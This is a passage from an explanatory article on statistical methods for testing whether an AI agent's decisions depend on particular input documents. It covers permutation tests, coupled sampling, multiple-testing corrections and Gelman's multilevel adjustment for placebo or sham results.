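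Yang and colleagues used a permutation test for repeated runs. For each patient, they pooled ten answers to the original text and ten to the edited text, divided the 20 at random into two groups and measured the difference between the groups, repeating this 10,000 times. Patients whose 20 answers were all the same could not affect the result, so only 7 to 80 of the 100 patients could, depending on the question, edit and model.

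This test checks whether the edit had any effect on these particular cases. To draw a conclusion about other cases of the same kind, the tester has to keep the labels for all of a case's runs together during the shuffle. Otherwise, one supplier with many runs could produce a significant result by itself.

### Using the same random numbers in both runs

Coupled sampling also reduces noise, by using the same random numbers to select the words in both runs. Suppose the agent has a 70% chance of approving each supplier after the real report and a 65% chance after the placebo. In a simple version, the software draws one number between 0 and 1 for both runs, and the agent approves the supplier in each run if the number is below its probability of approval.

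With separate draws, the decisions disagree in 44% of pairs, and the tester needs about 1,380 pairs to detect the 5-point difference. With shared draws, they disagree only when the number falls between 0.65 and 0.70, which happens in 5% of pairs, so the tester needs about 160 pairs.

The saving is rarely this large with real agents, because they write hundreds of words before deciding, and once one word differs, the same random numbers apply to different texts. The method also requires control over how the model samples its words, which many commercial services do not offer.

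A setting called a "seed" may control something other than the randomness that makes runs differ. In Wang's benchmark, it fixed only the false names of the companies. Returns differed by an average of 5.4 points between runs with the same seed and 5.2 points between runs with different seeds. Small changes to the program between the same-seed runs may have increased their difference, but there is no sign that sharing a seed reduced the variation.

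Coupled sampling also does not change the agent's sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues regard it as a complement to a paraphrase baseline, because coupled sampling controls for randomness in the output and the baseline controls for incidental changes in the input.

### Testing many inputs

A tester who checks every document in a file runs many tests, and some will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 12 documents, each p-value has to be below 0.0042, and the number of pairs needed in the first example rises from 470 to about 825. With 100 documents it rises to about 1,120, so the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of tests.

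The Holm correction is less strict and gives the same protection. Khan and Bhuyan used it for the three agents they tested on each dataset. For three p-values, it multiplies the smallest by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and stops at the first that is no longer significant.

Both corrections reduce the risk of falsely claiming that an agent depended on an input. They also make real dependence harder to detect, so a tester who treats every non-significant document as ignored will more often accuse the agent of citing documents it didn't use. To protect the agent from false accusations, the tester has to use equivalence tests and apply the correction to those.

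Arcuschin and colleagues tested 30 to 190 possible influences on each model, with 766 to 2,500 pairs for each influence. They cut the cost by about a third by checking the results in stages and stopping some tests early. Checking repeatedly at the usual threshold would produce too many false positives, so their method uses a much stricter threshold for early checks. With an overall threshold of 0.05, a test would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to stop after a quarter of the cases, or below about 0.006 to stop halfway.

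They also dropped an influence when its estimated chance of becoming significant fell below 1%. This is a sensible way to search for large effects, but an influence dropped early has not passed an equivalence test and may still have a small effect.

### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant placebo

Suppose the real audit report raises approvals by 10 points compared with no report, with a standard error of 4 points (p = 0.01). The placebo report raises them by 5 points, with the same standard error (p = 0.21). Only the first result is significant, so the tester might conclude that the auditors' findings made the difference.

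The statistician Andrew Gelman has warned against this reasoning. The tester has to test the difference between the two effects, which here is 5 points. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

*Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) describes a case in which the mistake affected a public debate. In the 1980s, researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency tested whether magnetic fields changed the flow of calcium in chick brains. They ran 38 experiments at different frequencies and repeated each one as a "sham", with the field off. To correct for bias, they subtracted each sham result from the real one, then sorted the frequencies by statistical significance.

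The corrected effect was 0.160 at 15 hertz, about 3.0 standard errors from zero, and 0.074 at 30 hertz, or 1.6 standard errors. These two effects differ by only 1.2 standard errors, although the researchers and the press discussed why some frequencies had strong effects and others weak ones. Before the sham effect was subtracted, the effect at 30 hertz was 3.1 standard errors from zero, so much of the apparent contrast came from noise in the sham experiments.

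Subtracting a placebo estimate removes any bias the two experiments share, but it doubles the variance if both are equally noisy. Gelman and Vákár propose a multilevel model, which estimates from all the experiments together how much the bias really varies:

real result = effect + bias + noise

sham result = bias + noise

In a simplified version, where the bias averages zero and nothing is known about the effect in advance, the model subtracts only part of the sham result:

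adjusted effect = real result − k × sham result, where k = v / (v + s²)

Here v is the variance of the true bias across experiments and s is the standard error of the sham result. If the bias hardly varies, k is close to zero and the model subtracts almost none of the sham result. If the bias varies much more than the noise, k is close to one and the model subtracts nearly all of the sham result. In the chick experiments, the sham results averaged 0.01 and varied even less than expected from their standard errors, so there was little reason to subtract them.

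Gelman returned to the idea in an August 2026 blog post, *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, which discusses Miha Gazvoda's proposal to apply this model to placebo tests in general. Gelman points out that medical researchers usually subtract the placebo result even when it is mostly noise, while economists usually ignore it if it is not significant. He recommends a partial adjustment in both fields. With a single experiment, however, researchers cannot estimate from the data how much to adjust, and Gelman says he has no good example of using prior knowledge to decide.

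A reader of the post objected that this changes the purpose of the test. If researchers use the placebo to correct the main estimate, they need a second placebo to check whether the correction worked, and so on. The reader suggested equivalence testing instead.

Someone testing an agent can often avoid the extra noise by comparing the real report directly with the placebo. Both can use the same runs without a report as their baseline, so the baseline cancels out. The multilevel model is more useful when a tester examines many inputs with few cases for each. If 40 documents have 30 pairs each, some estimates will be large by chance. The model pulls the estimates towards the average by an amount that depends on how much the documents' true effects seem to differ. Ranking the documents by their raw estimates would probably put some of the noisiest ones at the top.
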